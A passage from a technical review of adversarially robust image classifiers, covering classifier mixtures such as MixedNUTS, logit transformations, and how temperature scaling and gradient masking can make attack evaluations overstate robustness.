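Sharpening widens the margin in this formula, but it can also raise the Lipschitz constants by making the probabilities change faster, so the certified distance can rise or fall. It can never exceed the distance at which the robust classifier alone would change its label.

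The experiments with certificates had mixed results. They used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input so that the smoothed network has a known Lipschitz constant. The experiments compared a mixture with a single smoothed network of the same clean accuracy. With the Lipschitz formula, the mixture certified more images at large distances and fewer at small ones, but the single network certified more images with a tighter formula designed for smoothed networks. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi suggest that smoothed networks may be unsuitable for mixing because their margins are often small when they correctly classify images with large alterations.

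The networks that are most robust in practice have no useful proven Lipschitz constants. Researchers estimate these networks' margins by attacking them, and a stronger attack might find smaller margins. The threshold rule is still correct for these networks, but nobody has proved that they meet it.

### A separate weight for each input

A fixed mixing weight $\alpha$ is a compromise, because a low weight suits clean images and a high weight suits most attacks. Adaptive smoothing, the method in the second 2023 paper, therefore uses another neural network to choose $\alpha$ for each input. This mixing network takes internal features from both classifiers and trains on clean and attacked images, much like an attack detector.

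Bai and colleagues prove that some choice of weights makes the mixture right whenever either classifier is right. However, they choose each weight by checking which classifier predicts the true label, so the proof doesn't show how to find good weights for new images.

The mixing network reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy was 10 points higher than the robust classifier's, but its robust accuracy was 4 points lower. The network also needs training, and attackers can target it too by trying to make it choose a low weight. In smaller experiments, it worked well against the kinds of attack it was trained on.

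### Reducing the standard classifier to a vote

*MixedNUTS* (2024) returns to a fixed weight and adjusts the classifiers' confidence instead. The standard classifier's mistakes under attack already have margins close to 1. Sharpening can barely raise those margins, but it can raise the smaller margins of correct predictions on clean images. The method therefore first sets the standard classifier's temperature to zero, which gives the predicted class a probability of 1 and every other class 0.

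This makes the mixture easy to analyse. If the two classifiers agree, their shared label wins. If they disagree, let $r$ be the robust classifier's label and $s$ the standard classifier's. The robust label wins if

$$p_r^{\text{rob}} - p_s^{\text{rob}} > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

and otherwise the standard label wins, ties aside. The robust classifier therefore acts as a selective classifier that hands doubtful inputs to the standard one.

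A map improves the trade-off only if it changes the order of the leads, so that more of the robust classifier's mistakes have smaller leads than its correct predictions under attack. Making every lead larger isn't useful in itself. If a map doubled every lead, changing $\alpha$ to double the threshold would give exactly the same labels as before, as long as the new threshold stayed below 1.

The zero temperature itself improves accuracy only slightly. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, with clean accuracy held at 82.8%, robust accuracy was 41.3% at $T = 1$, 41.4% at $T = 0.5$ and 41.6% at $T = 0$, a total difference of three images.

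### A map with three numbers

The robust classifier gets a nonlinear map with three adjustable numbers, $c$, $p$ and $s$:

1. Standardise the input's logits to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which also removes any shift.
2. Add $c$ to each of them.
3. Clamp low values towards zero. One option is ReLU, which sets negative values to exactly zero.
4. Raise the size of each value to the power $p$ and keep its sign.
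5. Multiply by $s$, then apply softmax.

In symbols, if $\tilde z_k$ is the standardised logit of class $k$ and $u_k = \text{clamp}(\tilde z_k + c)$, the new logit is

$$s \cdot \operatorname{sign}(u_k)\,|u_k|^p.$$

The following example uses ReLU with $c = -0.5$, $p = 3$ and $s = 5$:

| Step | One clear winner | Two close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised logits | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 | 0.8, 0.6, −1.4 |
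| Add $c$ | 0.91, −1.21, −1.21 | 0.3, 0.1, −1.9 |
| Clamp | 0.91, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
| Cube | 0.76, 0, 0 | 0.027, 0.001, 0 |
| Multiply by $s$ | 3.82, 0, 0 | 0.135, 0.005, 0 |
| Margin without the map | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Margin with the map | 0.94 | 0.04 |

Cubing shrinks values below 1, so the classes that were close end up with almost equal logits. The clear winner's value is also below 1, so cubing shrinks it too, but multiplying by 5 then makes it larger than it was before cubing.

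A threshold anywhere between 0.09 and 0.71 would have separated these two inputs without the map. The map matters for inputs whose order it changes, which can happen with four classes:

| Standardised logits | Margin without the map | Margin with the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.75, −0.75, −1.2 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.25, −1.65 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

After the map, a threshold of 0.3 protects the first label from being changed but allows the second to be corrected, which no threshold could do before. This helps only if predictions like the first are right more often than predictions like the second, so the three numbers have to be fitted to data.

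Standardising can also change which inputs have the larger margins, because dividing by the standard deviation acts as a different temperature for each input. In an example from *MixedNUTS*, the logits (0.9, 1, 1.1) and (−2, 1, 1.1) have margins of 0.035 and 0.049 before standardising, and 0.51 and 0.03 afterwards. The first output has low confidence across all three classes, while in the second only the top two are close. According to the paper, the second pattern is more likely when a prediction is wrong.

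With only two classes, standardising turns the logits into 1 and −1 unless they are equal. Every prediction then has the same margin, so the method as described can't separate good predictions from bad ones.

### Fitting the map

The ideal map and weight would maximise the mixture's clean accuracy while keeping its robust accuracy above a chosen level. Searching for them directly would require attacking a new mixture for every candidate setting, so *MixedNUTS* instead solves a problem that involves only the robust classifier. It minimises the share of the robust classifier's clean mistakes whose margin reaches the threshold $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, because the standard classifier can't correct those. It also requires the margin to reach this threshold for a chosen fraction, the retained share, of the robust classifier's correct predictions under attack.

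The search takes a set of labelled images, 1,000 by default, and works as follows:

1. Save the robust classifier's standardised logits for the clean images it gets wrong.
2. Attack it on the same images, looking for the alteration that gives the smallest margin. Save the logits for the images it still gets right.
3. Try 512 combinations of $s$, $p$ and $c$, eight values of each. For each combination, compute the margins of the attacked images and set the threshold so that exactly the retained share reach it.
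4. Choose the combination that leaves the fewest clean mistakes at or above its threshold.
5. Convert that threshold $q$ into a mixing weight, $\alpha = 1/(1+q)$.

The attack takes about an hour for CIFAR-100 and almost three hours for ImageNet on one graphics processor. The rest takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. The search does not use the standard classifier, so a user can later swap in a better one without repeating the search.

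Very few images determine the threshold. On CIFAR-100, the robust classifier gets about 430 of the 1,000 attacked images right. With a retained share of 98.5%, only the six or seven of these with the smallest margins may fall below the threshold. Searching with 300 images gave results similar to the default, but searching with 100 raised clean accuracy from 82.8% to 85.1% and lowered robust accuracy from 41.6% to 39.5%. With 100 images, the permitted 1.5% is less than one image, so a single margin sets the threshold.

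### Where the approximation is imperfect

The simpler problem rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the standard classifier is right on every clean image that the robust one gets right. This isn't strictly true of real networks, but exceptions don't weaken the requirement on robust accuracy. The second is that the map doesn't change any label that the robust classifier predicts.

The default clamp, GELU, slightly violates the second assumption. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips to about −0.17 at an input of −0.75, then rises back towards zero as the input falls further. An input of −0.5 becomes −0.15 and an input of −3 becomes −0.004, which reverses the order of the two classes. This can change the predicted label only if every logit is negative after adding $c$. In that case, at all three fitted settings, the new logits are so close to zero that the standard classifier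 determines the label anyway. On its own, the transformed robust classifier had a clean accuracy of 93.25% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.27% before the transformation, and its clean accuracy did not change on the other two datasets.

The proof that the simpler problem finds the best clean accuracy also assumes that the robust classifier's margin is unrelated to whether the standard classifier is right. This is doubtful because images that are hard for one network are often hard for the other. To fix this, the paper suggests counting only the robust classifier's mistakes on images that the standard classifier gets right.

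The proof also has a gap when there are more than two classes. It assumes that if the robust classifier's margin is below the threshold and the standard classifier is correct, the mixture will be correct too. But the margin measures the robust classifier's lead over its runner-up, and the true class may be further behind. Suppose the robust classifier gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and the third class is correct. At $\alpha = 0.8$, its margin of 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.25, yet even if the standard classifier gives the third class a probability of 1, the mixture gives the first class 0.40 and the third only 0.24. The search therefore overestimates how many mistakes the standard classifier can correct.

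Another approximation is that the search attacks the standardised classifier once instead of attacking each transformed version. On CIFAR-100, the search estimated that mixing would be unable to correct 50.0% of the robust classifier's mistakes on clean images. Recalculating after attacking the transformed classifier itself gave 66.7%. The search still found useful settings, but it overestimated their quality.

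### The fitted settings

| Dataset | $s$ | $c$ | $p$ | $\alpha$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.00 | −1.10 | 4.00 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.612 | −2.14 | 3.57 | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| ImageNet | 0.0235 | −0.286 | 2.71 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

The standard classifier gets between 0.1% and 1.4% of the weight, but it can still change many labels because the map makes the robust classifier's doubtful predictions almost uniform. On CIFAR-100, a doubtful prediction gives each of the 100 classes a probability of about 0.01, so an extra 0.014 for one class decides the label. If no other class has a high logit, the standard classifier cannot change the robust classifier's label once that label's standardised logit exceeds about 3.4, out of a maximum of 9.95.

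All three CIFAR-10 values are at the edge of the range searched, so better ones may lie outside it. This also weakens the paper's evidence that one network's settings will suit another. Three robust CIFAR-10 networks all received $s = 5$ and $c = -1.1$, but these settings may match only because the search stopped at the same limits.

### Accuracy on three datasets

The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, measured with versions of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture:

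| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.50%, 0.00% | 91.38%, 0.00% | 86.18%, 0.00% |
| Robust | 93.27%, 71.07% | 75.22%, 42.67% | 78.92%, 59.56% |
| Mixed, with the map | 95.19%, 69.71% | 83.08%, 41.80% | 81.48%, 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy, about half of the gap between the robust and the standard classifier, and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it closes a little over a third of the gap and loses slightly more robust accuracy, 1.36 and 1.06 points respectively.

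The mixtures kept about 98% of the robust classifiers' robust accuracy on every dataset, slightly below the researchers' targets of 98.5% for the two CIFAR datasets and 99% for ImageNet.

On CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing used the same two networks as MixedNUTS. Its clean accuracy was 2.1 points higher and its robust accuracy 3.1 points lower. MixedNUTS is simpler because its fixed map needs no extra network.

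### How much comes from the map

Mixing improves the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness even without transforming the logits. In the adaptive smoothing paper, Bai and colleagues mixed two CIFAR-10 networks with a fixed weight and matched IAAT, which trains a single network to balance the two goals, at 89.19% clean accuracy and 53.73% accuracy under a PGD attack. Changing the weight also let them choose other balances, whereas IAAT provides only one.

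*MixedNUTS* reports higher clean and robust accuracy than plain mixing on all three datasets. An experiment on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images gives an idea of the size of the difference:

| Mixture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 77.6% | 39.9% |
| GELU only | 77.9% | 40.4% |
| Full fitted map | 82.8% | 41.6% |

The robust classifier alone had a robust accuracy of 43.0% on a 1,000-image subset and a clean accuracy of 75.2% on the full test set. Plain mixing raised clean accuracy by roughly 2 points and lowered robust accuracy by 3, while mixing with the fitted map raised clean accuracy by more than 7 points and lowered robust accuracy by about 1.4. Most of the benefit in this experiment came from changing the robust classifier's confidence.

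It's less clear how much of that benefit requires a nonlinear map. The full map differs from plain mixing in several ways, including standardisation, a fitted scale and a power. Temperature scaling of the standardised logits is the special case with $p = 1$ and no clamp, so if the search covers that case, the full map can do no worse on the quantity the search minimises. The paper doesn't report how much better it does. Fitting a mixture with only a temperature for the robust classifier would show how much the nonlinearity adds.

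One of the paper's tests replaces the clamp with a "linear" function that leaves the values unchanged. The full map is still strongly nonlinear because it keeps the power, and without a clamp the search chose powers of 10.5 and 9.14. On CIFAR-100, the share of clean mistakes out of reach was 0.504 without a clamp and 0.500 with ReLU or GELU. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.671 for all three. The test therefore shows only that the clamp adds little to accuracy when the power can adjust. The researchers chose GELU because it needed smaller powers and scales, which reduces numerical problems. They advise against an exponential map for the same reason.

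### The cost of running two networks

The mixture needs no training, but it has to run both classifiers on every input. Compared with the robust classifier alone, this raises the amount of arithmetic by 25% on CIFAR-10, 39% on CIFAR-100 and 101% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the number of stored parameters rises from 267 million to 500 million.

A single network of the same size might use those resources better. To check, the researchers trained a larger network with TRADES, a method whose settings control the balance between clean and robust accuracy. The larger network was no better than the original TRADES network, and both mixtures, with and without the map, had better trade-offs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. However, the researchers kept the smaller network's training schedule, which they think was unsuitable for the larger one. The comparison shows that extra size doesn't automatically help,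 but a well-trained large network might still match or beat the mixtures.

### Training for wider margins

Two papers study mixtures of experts, which divide work among several smaller networks. *Divided We Fall* (2025) combines experts through a soft gate and uses randomized adversarial training. In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) build more directly on the margin rule. They mix a standard and a robust classifier, each with four experts and a router that picks one for each input.

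They adapt the certified distance to this design and conclude that widening the robust classifier's margin is the most practical way to increase that distance. To widen it, they continue training both classifiers in alternating steps instead of transforming the robust classifier's logits. One step trains the robust classifier on attacked images, and the next trains both classifiers to lower the mixture's log loss on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the margin widened for all ten classes, from 1.25% for ships to 14.42% for dogs.

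The table shows the effect of this joint training at $\alpha = 0.7$:

| Mixture | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack on the whole mixture | AutoAttack on the standard half |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, separate training | 89.81% | 33.64% | 14.34% |
| CIFAR-10, joint training | 92.29% | 54.55% | 45.55% |
| TinyImageNet, separate training | 80.74% | 51.27% | 26.88% |
| TinyImageNet, joint training | 84.91% | 52.91% | 28.82% |

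Attacking only the standard half of the mixture did more damage in every row than attacking the whole mixture, which is the attack Zhang and colleagues emphasise. The last column is therefore the better guide to robust accuracy. By that measure, joint training helped greatly on CIFAR-10 but only slightly on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

Joint training requires access to both networks and lacks the main convenience of a fitted map, which works with classifiers someone else has already trained. The experiments compare joint training with plain mixing but not with a map like the one in *MixedNUTS*, so they don't show which approach widens the useful margins more.

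## Attack tests: real resistance or a failed measurement

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried, so testing with only weak attacks overestimates it. Changing a classifier's confidence can weaken an attack, because many attacks use that confidence to choose how to alter the inputs.

### A map can't move the boundaries

An adversarial example exists if a permitted alteration to an input can change the label the classifier gives it. A label-preserving map gives every possible input, including every altered one, the same label as before. The same adversarial examples therefore exist with and without the map, and a single classifier's true robust accuracy can't change. If its measured robust accuracy rises, the attack has become worse at finding those examples.

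This works because an attack test can only err by overstating the classifier's resistance. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the altered input through the classifier, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor.

The argument applies to every positive temperature, including one that depends on the input, and to every order-preserving map of the logits. It doesn't cover retraining or applying a map before averaging with another model, because both can move the decision boundaries.

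Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, measured how large the false gain can be. They took a language model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and lowered its temperature until its average confidence was 99.98%. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%. They then ran four standard attacks that change words or letters. The table shows accuracy under each attack:

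| Attack | Original model | Sharpened model | Sharpened model, attacked through a recalibrated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

For the last column, they fitted a temperature to a copy of the sharpened model, used the copy to search for altered reviews, and tested those reviews on the sharpened model. Almost all of the apparent gain disappeared in this test.

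Extreme flattening also disrupted some of the attacks. It raised accuracy under DeepWordBug to 32.18%. Average confidence was 50.00007% on ordinary reviews and 50.00004% on altered ones. Near 0.5, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000006 percentage points apart, so the two averages differ by only about five rounding steps, which gives an attack that compares such scores little usable information.

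Some training methods produce the same illusion by accident. Raina and colleagues found that rescaling gradients during training, a step in one published defence, made models almost 100% confident. That defence scored 66.73% under the DeepWordBug attack, but 22.89% after recalibration.

### How large logits hide the gradient

Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of the log loss, which attack papers usually call cross-entropy. It shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. If $y$ is the true class, the slope of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is

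$$\frac{1}{T}\bigl(p_k(T) - [k = y]\bigr),$$

where the bracket is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. When the classifier is right and nearly certain, $p_y$ is almost 1 and every other probability is almost 0, so all the slopes are close to zero.

Suppose there are two classes and the true class's logit is 10 higher than the other's. The slopes are about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ in size at $T = 1$ and about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ at $T = 0.5$. At $T = 0.05$ they are about $10^{-86}$, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store, so the computer records zero.

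A small gradient doesn't always hinder the attacker. The PGD attack usually changes each pixel by a fixed amount and uses only the sign of the gradient, so halving the gradient makes no difference. But a gradient of zero has no sign, and rounding errors can flip the sign of one that is close to zero. The gradient then no longer points towards adversarial examples that still exist, which is called gradient masking.

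With three or more classes, temperature also changes the gradient's direction. The gradient combines the directions towards each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight is on the most probable wrong class. A high temperature spreads the weight over all the wrong classes, which may lie in different directions.

### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed a defence that became the best-known case of gradient masking by logit scale. It adapted the distillation method of Hinton and colleagues, using two networks of the same size. Both train at a high temperature, with the second learning to imitate the first, and the second then runs at $T = 1$. In the paper's tests, this cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to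 5.11% on another, with little loss of accuracy. The paper also reports that gradients shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$ and presents this as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to changes in its input.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave a simpler explanation. Training a network at $T = 100$ divides its logits by 100, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger. Running it at $T = 1$ removes that division, which has much the same effect as sharpening an undistilled network with $T = 0.01$. On a network for handwritten digits, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 without distillation to 482 with it.

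Carlini and Wagner repeated the attack with two smaller changes and the logits again divided by 100. It succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network and needed to change slightly more pixels. They warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

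*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that in most cases the distilled network's probabilities for the wrong classes were so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero. The gradient then became zero as well, so several older attacks stopped making progress.

An attack that uses logits instead of probabilities can still fail. One older logit-based attack failed because it treated every change in a logit as equally important. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the prediction, but lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change it completely.

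A follow-up paper, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), accepts that the original method masked gradients instead of reducing the network's errors. It adds that attackers could get around the masking by finding adversarial examples for a different network, since these often work on the distilled one too.

### Losses that ignore the scale

Evaluators now commonly test classifiers with several losses that respond differently to the scale of the logits. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, compare the main ones. Below, $z_{\max}$ and $p_{\max}$ belong to the strongest wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits:

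| Loss | Formula | Effect of dividing all logits by $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ | Gradient can vanish or change direction |
| Logit margin | $z_{\max} - z_y$ | Gradient changes size but not direction |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | $(z_{\max} - z_y)/(z_{(1)} - z_{(3)})$ | None |
| Probability margin | $p_{\max} - p_y$ | Gradient can vanish or change direction |

For the logits (10, 4, 3), with the first class correct, DLR is −6/7 at every temperature. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change it either.

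An attack loss can work well even if it is sensitive to the scale of the logits. Across 29 robust image classifiers, Xie and colleagues got the lowest robust accuracy with the probability margin loss, by 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points. This loss worked well partly because robust classifiers are seldom extremely confident. On a heavily sharpened classifier, it would fail for the same reason as cross-entropy.

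A nonlinear map can make an attack fail with any of these losses, because where a clamp or an exponential is nearly flat, it multiplies the gradient of a logit by a number close to zero. For a single classifier, evaluators can remove the map, attack the original logits, and then test the altered inputs on the model with the map restored.

They also add tests that use no gradients, such as AutoAttack's Square, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. If Square succeeds on images that the gradient-based parts missed, the gradients were probably misleading. But Square still needs scores that respond to small changes, and the experiment on film reviews shows that extreme confidence can make attacks of this type fail too.

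Attacks themselves need testing. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench, which gives each attack the same computing budget and measures how close it comes to the smallest successful alteration found by any of the tested attacks. This identifies attacks that are weaker than their competitors, but it can't expose a weakness that all of them share.

### Training at a high temperature

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness*, report a large gain in robustness from temperature alone. They trained networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 on ordinary images, then tested and attacked them at $T = 1$. The table shows a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, under PGD with 20 steps and under an attack that uses a margin loss from Carlini and Wagner:

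| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

The decision-region argument doesn't apply here, because training at a different temperature produces a different network. But 94.29% is not believable as a measure of robustness, since the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, which are trained on attacked images, reach about 71% under AutoAttack.

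Xuan and colleagues explain the result by the direction of the gradient. At a high training temperature, an image's features end up about equally far from every wrong class. An attack based on cross-entropy is then pulled towards all the wrong classes at once and makes little progress. In support, they measured these distances and found that they become more equal as the temperature rises. They also argue that the test is fair because the attacks ran at $T = 1$, which they say leaves the gradients at full strength.

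Running the attack at $T = 1$ is more likely to be the problem. Models built with defensive distillation were also trained at a high temperature and tested at $T = 1$, which made their logits so large that the gradient vanished. The same mechanism would explain why accuracy under PGD jumps from 0.56% to 91.09% between training temperatures of 10 and 30, while accuracy under the margin attack rises by less than 4 points. The gradient rounds to zero abruptly, which fits the jump under PGD, and a real gain in resistance should appear under both attacks.

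Even if their explanation is correct, it describes an attack that searches badly. They acknowledge that the networks don't resist targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong class. Robust accuracy falls whenever an attack changes a right label to a wrong one, so successful targeted attacks lower it too. They set aside DLR and FAB, which are both used in AutoAttack, because these attacks choose a target class themselves. They report no results for AutoAttack, for any gradient-free attack, or for PGD with the logits divided by the training temperature.

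The network trained at $T = 100$ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 37.32%, and probably much less. The margin attack was weak in these tests. It left the network trained at $T = 1$ with an accuracy of 19.19%, although PGD had fooled that network on every image. So the rise from 19.19% to 37.32% isn't good evidence of a real gain either.

Training at a high temperature may still provide some benefit. Raina and colleagues trained their review classifier at $T = 200$ and recalibrated it before each attack, which removes the effect of scale. Its accuracy under attack was 3 to 14 points higher than that of a recalibrated model trained at $T = 1$, depending on the attack, and its clean accuracy was 1 point lower. They suggest that this training moves inputs further from the class boundaries, but leave a rigorous explanation to future work. The image study lacks this recalibration check,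 but Raina and colleagues tested only four attacks, all on text.

### Testing a mixture that has no gradient

Mixed classifiers are harder to judge. Transforming the logits of one half can make the mixture more robust, but it also makes gradient attacks on the mixture difficult, so a measured increase in robust accuracy may not be real.

The mixture in *MixedNUTS* has two such obstacles. Setting the standard classifier's temperature to zero makes its output jump from one class to another, so its gradient is zero or undefined. The nonlinear map on the robust classifier is also almost flat for low logits.

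To get around both, the researchers built a smooth stand-in for the mixture. It uses the standard classifier's ordinary probabilities and, for the robust classifier, a weighted average of 90% ordinary and 10% transformed probabilities. They used the stand-in's gradients to search for altered images, then tested those images on the real mixture. The stand-in is reasonable because a temperature of zero never changes the standard classifier's label.

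This attack produced the robust accuracy of 41.80% given earlier for CIFAR-100. A weaker attack, which kept the smooth version of the standard classifier but didn't bypass the nonlinear map, gave 42.97%. Although the difference is small, the weaker attack would have made the mixture look more robust than the robust classifier alone, which scores 42.67%.

With the weaker gradients, the gradient-free Square attack found 12 vulnerable images that the other parts of AutoAttack had missed. This was a sign of a problem, but it understated the size. The stronger test lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.17 points, or 117 of the 10,000 test images. With the full stand-in, Square found no additional images.

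The researchers also tried a second method, which keeps the real mixture's output when computing the loss and takes only the gradient from the stand-in. It gave slightly higher figures:

| Dataset | Attack through the stand-in | Real output with the stand-in's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.71% | 70.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.80% | 41.91% |
| ImageNet | 58.50% | 58.62% |

The entry in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses the second method because it works with unmodified attack software. The close agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but both rely on the same stand-in and could therefore miss the same weaknesses.

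They also attacked the robust classifier on its own, with and without the map. On samples of 1,000 images, its robust accuracy was 71.4% on CIFAR-10 and 57.5% on ImageNet in both cases. On CIFAR-100 it was 43.0% without the map and 43.3% with it, a difference of three images. These results are consistent with the decision-region argument, since the map almost never changes a label.

### An independent test

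Xie and colleagues included the ImageNet version of the MixedNUTS mixture in their comparison. The table shows its robust accuracy beside that of Swin-L, the network design it uses as its robust half:

| Attack | MixedNUTS mixture | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 67.55% | 59.47% |
| PGD with DLR | 61.05% | 59.80% |
| PGD with the logit margin | 59.79% | 59.31% |
| PGD with the probability margin | 59.20% | 57.97% |
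| AutoAttack | 58.31% | 57.26% |
| PMA+ | 58.22% | 57.20% |

PMA+ combines an attack based on the probability margin with part of AutoAttack. Its result for the mixture is close to the 58.50% in *MixedNUTS*, so a different team using a different attack found no large hidden weakness.

The choice of loss mattered far more for the mixture than for ordinary networks. Compared with PMA+, cross-entropy overstated robust accuracy by 9.3 points for the mixture but by only 2 to 4 points for the ten other ImageNet classifiers. A test that used only PGD with cross-entropy would have ranked the mixture well ahead of its robust half.

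The gap was wider still on 10,000 varied photographs from the web. These had no labels, so the researchers counted how often a classifier kept its original prediction under attack. The mixture kept its prediction for 29.46% of images under the cross-entropy attack and 16.64% under AutoAttack, compared with 20.66% and 16.30% for Swin-L.

In this study the mixture is about 1 point more robust than Swin-L under AutoAttack, while in *MixedNUTS* it is about 1 point less robust. Clean accuracies also differ slightly, so the two studies probably used different ImageNet images, but that alone doesn't easily explain why the order changed. A mixture can be more robust than the robust network in it, because the attacker has to overcome both networks with the same altered image. It's also possible that the attacks missed some of the mixture's weaknesses.

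An older mixture, adaptive smoothing, gives some reason to suspect this. When the study tested its CIFAR-10 version, robust accuracy was 68.06% under AutoAttack and 67.07% under 17 attacks together. For the other nine CIFAR-10 classifiers, the extra attacks lowered the figure by no more than 0.18 points. The researchers didn't run all 17 attacks on the MixedNUTS mixture, and they didn't test its CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 versions.

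### A defence that AutoAttack overrated

A much larger error occurred with "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. It feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, predicts from each of several layers, and combines these predictions with a nonlinear rule called CrossMax. The network isn't trained on attacked images. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

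CrossMax works on a table of logits with a row for each layer and a column for each class:

1. Subtract the highest value in each row from the whole row, so that every layer's top class scores 0.
2. Subtract the highest value in each column from the whole column.
3. For each class, output the third-highest value in its column.

The rule prevents one very confident layer from deciding the result. But the third step passes on only one layer's value for each class, and a tiny change to the image can switch which layer that is. The gradient is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a larger change.

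Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset. The first row of the table shows accuracy under the standard AutoAttack, and each later row adds an improvement to a PGD attack:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
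| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a version with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The second improvement replaces CrossMax with a plain average during the search, then tests the altered images on the real defence. It had a large effect on both datasets, and it uses the same idea as the stand-in for the MixedNUTS mixture. With only 100 images, each figure is uncertain by several points, which is too little to explain a fall from 48% to 14%.

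Two checks had already cast doubt on the original evaluation. A plot of the loss around an image showed sharp spikes, where a gradient-based search easily gets stuck. In the other check, Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found only 60% of these examples.

The defence had also seemed trustworthy because attacks on it produced changes that people could interpret, such as cat-like features when the target class was cat. Many robust networks have this property, but the re-evaluation shows that a network can have it and still be easy to attack.

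These results are a warning for any defence that combines outputs nonlinearly, including mixtures with transformed logits. MixedNUTS is less exposed because one of its two classifiers was trained on attacked images, it adds no random noise, and the attacks in its original evaluation bypassed the nonlinear steps. Its measured robust accuracy is still an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack could lower it.

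Attack tests can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In the first version of their report, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr allowed alterations ten times larger than the defence's stated limit, because of a programming error. Fort found the mistake. For the corrected version, the team saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original defence and data.
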